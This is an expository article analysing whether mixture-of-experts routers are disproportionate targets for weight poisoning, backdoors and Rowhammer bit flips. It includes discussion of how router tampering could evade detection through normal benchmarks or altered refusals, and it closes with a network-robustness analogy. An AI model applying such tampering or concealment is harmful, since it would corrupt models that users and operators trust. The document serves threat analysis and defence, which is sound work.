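# Tampering with routers and gates in mixture-of-experts models

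## How routers choose experts, and how few weights they hold

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that divides part of its work among many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each piece of input. Its main use today is in large language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small set of weights called the router, or gate, scores the experts for that token, and the layer runs only those with the highest scores. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored in a file or set of files called a checkpoint.

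The router holds a tiny fraction of the model's weights, but its scores determine which experts are used. An attacker who can change only a small part of a stored model might therefore have far more effect by changing the router than by changing the same number of weights elsewhere. Whether this is true depends partly on what the router computes and how large it is.

Gating is older than language models. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) traces it to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991 and by Jordan and Jacobs in 1994, in which a gate assigned inputs to specialised predictors. A survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), describes how GShard built this idea into the transformer (the standard architecture of language models) and was used to train a multilingual model of more than 600 billion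 weights on 2,048 processors. The Switch Transformer then cut the number of experts per token to one. *Mixtral of Experts*, by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), introduced Mixtral-8x7B, a widely used mixture-of-experts model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download them.

By September 2026 Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, could call mixture-of-experts the dominant architecture for frontier language models, and the open-weight releases bear them out. Kimi K3 was the largest of these when its weights came out in July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two models that DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, released, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 6 of 384. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model of 688 billion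 weights that uses 8 of 256, and *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) studies Cohere's Command A+, with 218 billion weights and 8 of 128. The two biggest models in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) series, with 375 billion and 36 billion weights, have the same design, and so do smaller models such as Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B, which *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) compares. (The "A4B" in such names gives the number of weights active for each token, here about 4 billion.)

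### From hidden state to output

A token arrives at a layer as a hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers that encodes what the earlier layers have computed about the token. The router is a matrix with one row of *d* weights for each of the layer's *N* experts.

1. It scores the experts. Expert *i*'s score is the product of its row with the hidden state, zᵢ = wᵢ · h: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Some routers also add a fixed number, the bias, so that zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ.
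2. It selects. Top-k routing keeps the set *S* of the *k* experts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
3. It turns the surviving scores into mixing weights that add up to 1, by means of the softmax function: gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts *j* in *S*.
4. It runs the chosen experts and adds up their outputs in those proportions: y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), where the sum runs over the experts *i* in *S*.

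The layer adds *y* to the hidden state and passes the result on. Designers choose whether to include biases in a router. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found no biases in the routers of Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-3.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3, but found non-zero biases in GPT-OSS-20B's.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, a token's scores might be 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.2. The layer keeps the first two experts. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.6) about 4.95, their mixing weights are 7.39/12.34 ≈ 0.60 and 4.95/12.34 ≈ 0.40, and the output is 0.60 E₁(h) + 0.40 E₂(h). The third expert contributes nothing, though its score was only 0.1 below the second's. Some software first applies the softmax to all four scores, which gives 0.41, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.07, and then rescales the top two to the same 0.60 and 0.40.

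That gap of 0.1 is the routing margin, the lowest score inside the chosen set minus the highest score outside it. Wong and colleagues use the same quantity to ask how precisely a computer must represent scores for a selection to hold, because a gap smaller than the rounding error can disappear. The margin matters because a small change in score can replace one expert with another, even though mixing weights change smoothly while the selection stays the same. If the second expert's score falls from 1.60 to 1.55, its mixing weight falls only from 0.40 to 0.39. At 1.45, that expert drops out and a different one supplies 38% of the output.

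Each layer has its own router, as the formulas in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) show. Mixtral, for example, selects two experts per token in each of its 32 layers. Later routers score a hidden state that earlier selections helped produce, so changing a choice in an early layer can alter choices in later ones.

Mixtral's experts show little specialisation by subject, despite their name. Jiang and colleagues found that the model used its experts in almost the same proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The patterns they did find looked more like syntax. Indentation in program code, for instance, went to the same experts each time, most clearly in the first and last layers. In the middle layers, consecutive tokens also had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

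### Selection biases, shared experts and balance

Recent large models depart from the basic recipe in ways that affect what an altered router could do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the most influential variant, which applies the sigmoid function to each raw score, mapping it to a number between 0 and 1, and then divides the chosen experts' scores by their sum. For the raw scores in the example, the sigmoid gives 0.881, 0.832, 0.818 and 0.550. The router still chooses the same two experts, but their mixing weights are now nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49, and the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.014. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the function that produced the scores, and margins from different models are not directly comparable.

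DeepSeek-V3 also has a bias for each expert, but uses it only to select experts. Adding 0.02 to the third expert's score of 0.818 moves it ahead of the second, but its mixing weight is still calculated from 0.818 and comes to 0.48. Changing one stored number can therefore add an expert to the selection or remove it without changing the formula for its mixing weight. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method in Kimi K3, whose router ranks experts by sigmoid score plus a "correction bias", takes the top 16 and normalises their unbiased scores. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the general scheme but replaces the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus.

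Many models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. The output then has one sum over the shared experts and another over the selected ones. DeepSeek-V3 and A.X K2 have one shared expert per mixture-of-experts layer, Kimi K3 has two, and Mixtral and Qwen3 have none. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) reports scaling experiments in which models with no shared expert tended to do worse than models with one, and adding a second helped little. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes the shared path as helping when routing is uncertain. Shared experts also limit what a router controls, since a token still gets their contribution when every routed choice is wrong. This offers little protection, because a single shared expert runs alongside the 8 or 16 experts that the router picks.

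Left to itself, a router in training tends to settle on a few favourites. Those experts get more practice, score higher and attract still more tokens, while the others learn little. The standard remedy, which *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) writes out, is an extra term in the training objective:

L = α N Σ fᵢ pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that went to expert *i*, pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave it, and α sets how strongly the term counts. The term equals α when the load is perfectly even and αN when one expert takes the entire load, so training favours an even load. The Qwen Team (2025) applied a version that measures the load across the global batch (*Qwen3 Technical Report*).

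DeepSeek-V3 relies mostly on its selection biases instead. After each training step, it lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raised that of every underloaded one by the same amount. This adjustment was 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens, and the biases were frozen for the last 500 billion. A very weak extra loss term also discouraged uneven use of experts within any single text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trigger the Straggler* that once training ends, a model typically runs with a fixed router and nothing restores the balance.

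### Experts on many processors

Balance matters for speed as well as for learning, because a big model's experts rarely fit on one processor. Expert parallelism divides each layer's experts among several processors. After the router selects experts for a token, the system sends the token's hidden state to the processors that host them, runs the experts there and returns their outputs for the weighted sum. Li and colleagues measured configurations that split Kimi K3's 896 routed experts across 8 processors, with 112 on each, or 32 processors, with 28 on each. In its own service, DeepSeek used units of 32 processors to process users' prompts, with eight experts and one spare copy on each, and 320 processors to generate answers, with one expert on each.

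The router affects both the output and how work is divided among processors. A layer can't finish until its busiest processor does, so a skewed router can slow a service down even if its answers stay good. DeepSeek's operators monitored the load and regularly updated which experts to duplicate, for example every ten minutes, which evens out ordinary swings in demand.

In Li and colleagues' implementation, each processor also needs its own copy of the router's weights, because it scores the tokens it starts out with. A tampered checkpoint would put the same altered router on every processor, while a fault in one processor's memory would alter only that processor's copy.

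### Counting the weights

A standard router has one weight for each pairing of an expert with an entry of the hidden state, so the number of router weights in a model is layers × hidden size × experts per layer. Mixtral has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4096 and 8 experts per layer, which gives 1,048,576 router weights. Zhang and colleagues put the model's total at 46.7 billion weights, so about one weight in 45,000 (0.002%) belongs to a router.

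The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 48 layers and 128 experts for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The comparison of fine-tuning methods that covers Gemma and GPT-OSS gives the model's hidden size as 2048, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives its total as 30.5 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, but the first three are dense, so only 58 have routers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has experts in all 61 layers, but in the first three a fixed hash function selects them from the token's identity, without using learned scores.

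| Model | Layers with learned selection | Hidden size | Routed experts per layer | Router weights | Share of all weights | Relative to weights active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 4096 | 8 | 1.05 million | 0.002% | 0.008% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2048 | 128 | 12.6 million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | 7168 | 256 | 106 million | 0.016% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58 | 7168 | 384 | 160 million | 0.010% | 0.3% |

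DeepSeek-V3's selection biases add 58 × 256 = 14,848 numbers to its count, too few to show in the table.

The last column compares the router with only the weights used on a given token, because the usual comparison makes the router look smaller. Each token uses all of the router's weights but only a small part of the expert weights, since the layer has to score every expert before choosing a few. Even by this measure, the router of a modern model is still only a few tenths of a percent.

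The router's share of the weights is nearly twenty times larger in Qwen3 than in Mixtral because Qwen3's experts are narrower. In the parameter formulas of Wong and colleagues, a typical expert has three matrices of size *d* × *s*, where *d* is the hidden size and *s* is the expert's internal width, so it has 3*ds* weights. Its row in the router has *d* weights. The ratio of router weights to expert weights is 1/(3*s*), so it does not depend on the number of experts or the hidden size. Mixtral's experts are 14,336 wide, which gives one router weight for about every 43,000 expert weights. Qwen3's are 768 wide, which gives one for every 2,304. The trend towards more and narrower experts therefore makes routers relatively larger.

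If this trend goes far enough, routers are no longer a negligible part of the model. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports training a small model with 1,024 experts in each of 8 layers and a hidden size of 1,024, for which a standard router would have taken 8.39 million weights, 10% of the model. *Self-Routing* (2026) calls router weights small at scale but "not negligible", and proposes reading the expert scores from the hidden state itself, without a router matrix. Wong and colleagues keep the matrix but factor it through a narrow bottleneck of width *r*, which reduces the count for a layer from *Nd* to *(N + d)r*. Both proposals aim at efficiency. In the large models in the table, the standard router is still a very small part of the model.

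About a million router weights at 16 bits each still come to nearly 17 million bits, and nothing so far shows that any particular one of them matters much. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes, however, that Mixtral's router is a negligible share of the parameters "yet fully determines which experts contribute" to a token. In one Mixtral layer, 4,096 router weights control access to each expert, which has 176 million weights.

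### Other things that go by the name of gate

Engineers use the word "gate" for more than one thing. The usual type of expert has its own gate matrix, which scales signals inside the expert and makes up a third of the expert's weights. This matrix is not part of the router and does not choose between experts.

Other gates do route, but on a different scale. In adapter mixtures such as MixLoRA, the experts are small sets of weights trained as additions to an existing model. Other systems choose between whole language models. *ScoutRoute* (2026) reviews such systems, several of which try to predict from the prompt which independently trained model will answer it well, to avoid running them all. *Mixture of Thoughts* (2025) places a two-layer router over a pool of frozen models with 45.75 billion weights in total; the router and the layers that connect the models add 0.8% to 3.4%. Someone who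 altered a gate that chooses between whole models could redirect an entire request. But the gate is outside those models, often as a separate program, and its operator can inspect or replace it without changing them. A router inside a mixture-of-experts layer is not independent in this way, because the experts were trained with it.

### Ways of altering a router, and who could use them

Tampering means changing a model's stored weights, which requires access to them in a file or in memory. Hostile input is a different kind of attack, which any user can attempt on an unaltered model. Zhang and colleagues cite an example in which adversarial prompts alone overload some of such a model's experts.

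Weight poisoning is tampering with a checkpoint before its users receive it. The attacker could be the original developer, an insider, an intruder who takes over the developer's account, or a stranger who downloads an open-weight model, alters it and publishes the result as a helpful variant. The stranger doesn't need to break in, but users must trust the upload. Zhang and colleagues assume this last kind of attacker, a malicious publisher who changes only the router and has no more access after release than any other customer.

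A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. Planting one requires influence over the model before release, either by poisoning the weights directly or by adding bad examples to the training data, but anyone who can put the trigger in the model's input can then use it. A poisoned checkpoint may have no backdoor, since an attacker may just want to make the model worse for everyone.

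A bit flip is a stored 0 becoming 1, or the reverse. Depending on the bit, a flip can reverse a weight's sign, make the weight enormous, or change it by less than rounding does. Some flips are hardware accidents, but attackers can also cause them. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so heavily that bits change in the rows beside them. Researchers have demonstrated it on the memory of ordinary processors and, more recently, of graphics processors. Lin and colleagues consider an attacker who rents time on the same physical server as the victim's model, without special privileges or physical access, and who knows the weights because the checkpoint is public. A Rowhammer flip changes the running copy of the model but not the file on disk, so an operator who checks only the file will find nothing wrong.

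## What it would mean for a router to be a disproportionate target

Anyone who can alter a router can usually alter other parts of the model too, so calling the router a disproportionate target means comparing it with those parts. Whether the claim is true depends on what "disproportionate" means.

Calling the router a disproportionate target can mean at least four things. One is that changing a router weight affects the output more, on average, than changing a weight elsewhere. Another is that random memory errors do much of their damage through the router. A third is that the most damaging change to the router does more harm than the most damaging change of the same size to another component. A fourth is that a real attacker, with limited access and a particular aim, would do best to target the router.

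A component can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose an invented model has a billion bits, divided between a small component and a large one:

| | Small component | Large component |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Chance that flipping a random bit in it spoils an answer | 2% | 0.01% |
| Harmful flips, out of a million spread evenly over the model | 2 | 100 |
| Accuracy lost to its worst single flip | 10 points | 60 points |

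A random bit flip in the small component is 200 times as likely to cause a failure as one in the large component. But only about 100 of a million random flips land in the small component, so it causes 2 of the 102 failures, and an operator worried about stray errors should look at the large component first. An attacker who can flip any one bit should also start there. Although the large component's average bit is almost harmless, flipping its worst bit does six times as much damage as flipping the small component's worst bit. If the attacker's hardware can't reach the large component's worst bit, the small component may be the better target.

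Real routers resemble the small component in at least one way. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports that a single error in a router can change which experts run and severely degrade performance, but that such errors are rare because the router holds under 0.1% of the model's weights.

### Random changes and chosen ones

The gap between average and worst-case damage can be very large. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) altered the weights of ResNet-34, an image-recognition network with 72.5% test accuracy. Small random changes to all the weights barely affected accuracy, but changes of the same size chosen to do damage cut it to 22.2%. When they altered only 100 weights, by larger amounts, random changes still had no noticeable effect, while chosen ones cut accuracy to 0.1%.

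Geometry largely explains why a small random change to a model's weights usually affects its error far less than a chosen change of the same size can. A change to *k* weights can be represented as an arrow *a* of length ε, and the gradient *g* lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases. The change alters the error by roughly *a · g*, which is largest, at ε‖g‖, when *a* points in the same direction as *g*. In a space of many dimensions, nearly every random arrow is almost perpendicular to any given direction. When *k* is large, a random change therefore has on average about √(2/(πk)) of the maximum effect, ignoring sign. For a million weights, about the size of Mixtral's router, that is 0.0008.

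A router that keeps working after thousands of random changes may therefore still fail disastrously after a different one. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the output changes smoothly, whereas a router's output jumps when a change in score exceeds the routing margin.

### The engineers' measure of vulnerability

Processor designers distinguish how often faults occur in a component from its architectural vulnerability factor (AVF), the probability that a fault there alters the running program's output. A branch predictor guesses what a program will do next so that the processor can start early. A fault there slows the program but never produces a wrong result, so its AVF is zero. The program counter holds the position of the next instruction, and almost any fault there affects the output, so its AVF is close to 100%. A component's error rate is its fault rate multiplied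 by its AVF, and the fault rate grows with the number of bits.

Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, adapted this measure to the weights of neural networks. They flipped a random bit in one component, ran the model on a test input and recorded whether a correct answer became wrong. The component's parameter vulnerability factor is the fraction of runs, out of as many as a million, in which this happened.

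In a recommendation model from Meta, one bit flip in the last block of layers spoiled 0.4% of predictions, while one in most of the model's lookup tables spoiled less than 0.0001%. Each prediction reads only a few entries from each table, so a damaged entry usually has no effect. Damage to an idle expert is harmless for the same reason, but the router is always in use.

A component can have a high factor and still cause few failures. In LeNet, a small image-recognition network, Jiao and colleagues found the highest factor in the first layer, which has 150 of the network's 44,190 weights. Only about one random flip in 300 would land there. They conclude that a fair comparison has to state its fault model, since the same number of flips is a much higher error rate in a small component than in a large one.

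Percentages can mislead even when the fault model is clear. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) gives the example of a program that stores the word "Hi" and prints it. The program runs for 8 steps and uses 16 bits of memory, so a flip can occur at 128 combinations of step and bit. Of these, 48 spoil the output and the other 62.5% are harmless. Adding four idle steps at the start raises the total to 192 and the harmless share to 75%, though the same 48 flips still spoil the output. The paper reports the same problem in a real program, where a protective measure raised the harmless share from 87% to 99% but made the program run so much longer that the number of harmful faults grew more than fivefold.

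They recommend comparing absolute numbers of failures instead of percentages. The warning applies to mixture-of-experts models because adding rarely used experts lowers the percentage of bit flips that do harm without making any router bit safer.

The vulnerability factor counts trivial and dangerous mistakes equally, so anyone who applies it to a language model must first decide what makes an answer wrong. It also averages over random faults, so it does not measure the worst case.

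### The argument in five premises

The argument that routers are disproportionate targets for real attackers has five premises:

1. The router concentrates control over the model's behaviour.
2. A change to the router does more than an equal change elsewhere.
3. Attackers can make such a change.
4. Ordinary use of the model does not reveal it.
5. The same attackers have no easier way to do the same harm.

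Defenders have a counter-premise, which is that a small target is cheap to guard.

The argument needs all five premises. Even an extremely fragile router could be a poor target if the attacker has a simpler option. The second premise also doesn't follow from the first, because even if the choice of experts matters a great deal, wide routing margins or shared experts might keep most small changes from having much effect.

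#### Concentrated control

How much the choice of experts matters can be tested by changing the selection while leaving the experts themselves alone. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports such a test on a model that uses 8 experts for each token. Choosing 8 at random raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1,667%. Drawing experts at random according to the router's own probabilities, so that the experts it scored highly remained likely to be chosen, raised it by 310%. Keeping the router's choices but discarding its mixing weights raised it by 49.7%. In that model, most of the router's influence comes from which experts it picks rather than how it weights them.

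This supports the premise, but overriding a router wholesale is weak evidence about the effect of altering a few of its weights. Disabling the experts also does severe damage. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports that silencing the experts in two small models raised perplexity about 15-fold in one and 24-fold in the other. The random choice of experts raised it nearly 18-fold. These figures come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the two kinds of damage, but they show that performance doesn't depend on the router alone.

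*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* also found that models trained with different routing arrangements reached similar quality, so no single arrangement seems essential, at least before training. This result is weaker evidence about a finished model, because its experts have adapted to one particular router. The evidence against the premise would be stronger if a finished model behaved much the same after many of its expert choices changed.

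#### A bigger effect than an equal change elsewhere

Testing this requires a control experiment that compares the effect of changing the router with the effect of an equal-sized change to other components. The difficulty is deciding what counts as equal. A hundred altered weights are 2.4% of the router row for one Mixtral expert, but only 0.00006% of the expert itself. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on the question being tested.

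If an attacker can flip only a few bits, a comparison between the router and other parts of the model should hold the number of flips constant. For accidental errors, it should hold the error rate per bit constant. A malicious publisher can rewrite the entire file, so neither limit matters much, and it makes more sense to compare how much harm each change does for the same loss of ordinary performance.

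Bit flips should also hit the same position within a number, in the same number format, because some positions matter far more than others. Random changes should be compared with other random changes, and deliberately chosen ones with others found through the same amount of searching. Searching only the router will find its worst change but won't show whether a worse one exists elsewhere. The controls should also include other small components that every token uses. Most experts are idle at any moment, so almost any other component will look powerful if it is compared only with experts.

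Published attacks don't always meet this standard. In their main text, for instance, Lin and colleagues compare the experts they chose with randomly picked ones, rather than comparing router changes with equal-sized changes to other weights. They also did not carry out the flips on live hardware.

If router changes did more harm than the same number of changes elsewhere, across several models and under matched conditions, that would support the premise that routers are a disproportionate target. If the same number of changes to, say, the attention weights, which combine information from different tokens, did equal harm in a given model, that would refute the premise for that model.

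#### Access

Schneier (1999) wrote in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" has no meaning without questions such as "Secure from whom?" If the attacker is a malicious publisher, they can change the router, but they can also change every other weight, so access alone gives them no reason to prefer the router.

Access is an obstacle to attacking a model in memory, because the hardware limits which bits will flip. If an attacker could flip one bit in 100,000, Mixtral's router would contain about 170 such bits and the whole model about 7.5 million. The router's small size makes each of its weights look important, but it also leaves the attacker fewer bits to flip.

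The best support for this premise would be a complete attack on hardware like that of a commercial service, with its normal protections on. A simulation that changes the chosen bits in software shows only what would happen if the attack worked. Evidence that error-correcting memory reliably stops the necessary bit flips, or that an attacker can rarely reach the bits that cause damage, would count against it.

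#### Going unnoticed

Large effects are usually easy to notice. An operator would soon spot an 18-fold rise in perplexity and reload the model. To stay hidden, a change has to affect only rare inputs or behavior that nobody routinely checks, such as whether the model refuses certain requests.

Good evidence that router tampering can be concealed would be an altered model whose benchmark scores, response times and balance of work between experts all stay within their normal range. Benchmark scores alone are a weak test. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 typical questions has about a 90% chance of containing no such input. Router tampering also needs to be compared with tampering with other weights. If both are equally hard to notice, concealment gives an attacker no reason to choose the router. A routine statistic that shifted whenever a router attack succeeded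 would refute the premise that router tampering is hard to notice.

#### No easier route

Testing the last premise requires comparing the resources that different methods would take for the same attacker to do the same harm. A publisher who wants a model to answer dangerous questions might retrain its experts and leave the router alone. A customer with no access to the weights might get the same answers with a cleverly written prompt. If any method does the same harm with fewer resources than tampering with the router, the premise is false for that attacker. Supporting the premise is harder, because it requires trying the plausible alternatives and finding that they fail or take more resources. The result may also differ between attackers, since someone who can flip a dozen bits has far fewer alternatives than someone who controls the whole checkpoint.

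#### Cheap to guard

At 16 bits per weight, a spare copy of Mixtral's router takes about 2 megabytes, compared with 93 gigabytes for the whole model. Defenders could therefore check or duplicate the router far more often than the rest of the model.

Partial protection can work well against accidents. Huang and colleagues applied error checks to selected calculations in three dense language models, which have no routers. Checking about 31% to 32% of the matrix multiplication work prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from random errors. An attacker, however, would avoid the protected parts. Protecting the router is therefore most useful if tampering with it does much more damage than tampering with anything else. If tampering with other weights does almost as much damage, an attacker can target those instead.

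A fair test of the counter-premise would measure the resources needed to protect the router and the harm an attacker could still do after adapting to the protection. It would also compare those resources with what it takes to check the whole model, because if a full check needs few enough resources, the router's small size saves the defender very little.

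## Hubs in network theory, and how far a router resembles one

The premise that a router concentrates control resembles an older claim that some networks keep working after many of their nodes fail at random but stop working when someone removes a few well-chosen ones. A network is a set of nodes and the links between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node with a far higher degree than most. If routers were hubs in this sense, network theory might predict how much random damage a mixture-of-experts model can take and how little deliberate damage would ruin it.

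### Random and targeted removal

Albert, Jeong and Barabási made the best-known version of the claim in 2000, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so the average node had four links. In the first, links joined random pairs of nodes, and most nodes had close to four links. Physicists call this an exponential network because nodes with many more links than average are exponentially rare.

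The second network grew one node at a time. Each new node linked to existing nodes with a probability proportional to the number of links they already had, a rule called preferential attachment. Nodes that gain many links early become hubs, and the degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to 1/*k*³. Networks with power-law degrees are called "scale-free". In drawings of the two types with 130 nodes each, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to 27% of the nodes in the exponential network and more than 60% in the scale-free one.

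Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of the nodes did not change this length, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the exponential network, paths grew steadily longer under both kinds of removal.

They also recorded when the largest connected cluster broke into small pieces. Under random removal the scale-free network never broke up suddenly. It shrank as single nodes dropped off. Targeted removal gave a sharp breaking point, and they found the same in two real networks:

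| Network | Nodes | Links | Share of best-connected nodes removed at break-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential model | 10,000 | 20,000 | 28% |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | 20,000 | 18% |
| Sample of the web | 325,729 | about 1.5 million | 6.7% |
| Map of the Internet | 6,209 | 12,200 | 3% |

Each node in the Internet map was an autonomous system, a whole network run by a single operator such as an Internet provider. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen the average path, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled its length. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, reported that random losses of up to 60% of nodes were harmless.

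Path length is an awkward measure of damage because nodes in separate pieces have no path between them. If researchers measure only the largest piece, a broken network can have a shorter average path than an intact one. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, by Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, gives a five-node example in which the average path is 1.3 steps in a connected network and 1.0 in the largest piece of a broken one. The paper instead averages the inverse of the distance between nodes, counting a missing path as zero, and the connected network then scores 0.85 and the broken one 0.3. With this measure, too, scale-free networks tolerated random losses but were extremely vulnerable to targeted ones.

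### Why losing the hubs matters so much

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, used percolation theory to explain why the Internet tolerates random failures. Percolation theory is the study of when scattered connections join into a cluster that spans a whole system. This cluster, called the giant component, holds a fixed share of the nodes however large the network is.

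Imagine following a link to the node at its end. For the cluster to continue, that node needs, on average, at least one link besides the one just used, which makes two in all. A node with six links is at the end of six times as many links as a node with one, so the nodes reached this way have more links than the average node. Their mean degree is

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

which is the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. The giant component exists while κ is above 2 and disappears when κ falls to 2.

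A node reached along a link has on average κ − 1 further links. If accidents remove a random fraction *p* of all nodes, each of those links still leads somewhere with probability 1 − *p*, so κ falls to 1 + (κ − 1)(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 2 gives the fraction at which the giant component disappears:

p = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

With κ = 5, this is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. With κ = 50 it is 1 − 1/49, or about 98%.

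The first of these values can be used to check the original experiment. In a network with random links, κ is the mean degree plus one, so the exponential network with four links per node has κ = 5 and should survive the random loss of nearly three quarters of its nodes. Albert and colleagues reported that it broke up at 28% under both random and targeted removal, which is far too low for random removal.

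For targeted removal, the 28% figure is at least roughly right. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues solved the general case in which a node's chance of removal depends on its degree. By their equations, this network breaks apart when about 36% of its nodes are removed, if the best-connected nodes go first. The threshold is somewhat lower if the attacker ranks the remaining nodes again after each removal, as Albert and colleagues did. Even a network without real hubs can therefore withstand about twice as much accidental loss as deliberate loss, and hubs widen that gap.

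Hubs raise κ because it depends on the square of the degree, and a few very large degrees dominate a sum of squares. In an infinitely large power-law network whose degree distribution falls off as 1/*k*³ or more slowly, κ has no upper limit, and the giant component survives any random loss of nodes below 100%. Cohen and colleagues took the exponent for the Internet to be about 2.5, which makes κ roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, κ is about 100, and about 99% of the nodes must be lost at random to destroy the giant component.

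The same dependence on hubs makes targeted removal effective. Cohen, Erez and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*. Removing the hubs lowers the highest degree left in the network, and it takes links away from all the nodes that were attached to them.

An invented network of 100,000 nodes shows the size of both effects. Suppose 97,000 nodes have 3 links each and 3,000 hubs have 97 each, with the links joining nodes at random. The mean degree is 5.82 and the mean squared degree is 291, so κ is 50 and the network survives the random loss of up to 98% of its nodes. Removing just the hubs, which are 3% of the nodes, brings it to its breaking point. The remaining nodes all started with 3 links, which alone would lower κ to 3. They also lose half their links on average, because the hubs held half of all the link ends, so κ falls to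 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, the threshold at which the network breaks apart.

In a power-law network with an exponent of 2.5, removing the most connected 1% of nodes destroys about 22% of the links, because the share of links lost is the cube root of the share of nodes removed. Cohen and colleagues add that paths become much longer near the threshold, so communication becomes inefficient even before the network breaks up.

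Such a network can look fragile or robust, depending on how the damage is counted. Callaway and colleagues found that, for an exponent of 2.7, removing about 1% of the nodes destroyed the giant component, which makes the network look fragile. But that meant removing every node with more than about 10 links, which makes it look robust. They point out that both descriptions are correct. The same ambiguity applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's routers, which are 0.010% of the model but contain 160 million weights.

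### The real Internet's core

Engineers objected to this theory's most striking example, the Internet. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, showed that a list of degrees is a poor guide to how a network behaves, because networks with the same degrees can be wired very differently. They compared toy networks with identical degrees. One had its hubs at the centre. Another imitated Abilene, an academic network whose backbone joined 11 American cities, and had its hubs at the edge, where they gathered many slow connections from users. The machines in its core had few links, all fast.

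Real networks look like the second design for practical reasons. A machine that forwards traffic can handle only so much data per second, so the more links it has, the less each can carry. Long-distance links are also expensive. In the model, the engineered network could carry 576 gigabits per second and the hub-centred one only about 5, because its hubs became bottlenecks. Deleting the worst-case nodes severely disrupted the hub-centred network, while the engineered one kept most of its traffic. Even after substantial damage, the engineered network carried more than the hub-centred one had carried intact.

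The nodes in Albert and colleagues' map were whole providers, so the map did not show such machines. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* objects that a link in that map represents a business relationship, so physically attacking a node is "largely meaningless". A simulation would also have to include how providers' equipment detects a failure and finds other routes. Zhou and Mondragón did confirm, in *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models*, that the provider map is extremely fragile when someone deletes its nodes. The calculation was therefore sound, but it describes the Internet less well than it describes the map.

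Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real weakness is parts that "fail on", meaning they keep operating but misbehave. The Internet is much less vulnerable to parts that "fail off", because its protocols work around any component that stops working. Failing on is most dangerous when an attacker hijacks the mechanisms that other parts rely on. Their examples include worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks.

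### Do hubs need a power law?

Researchers also dispute how common scale-free networks are. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 network datasets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Only 4% met their strictest criteria, and 49% did not meet even the weakest. In 88% of cases a log-normal distribution, which can also have a long tail of high degrees, fitted at least as well as a power law.

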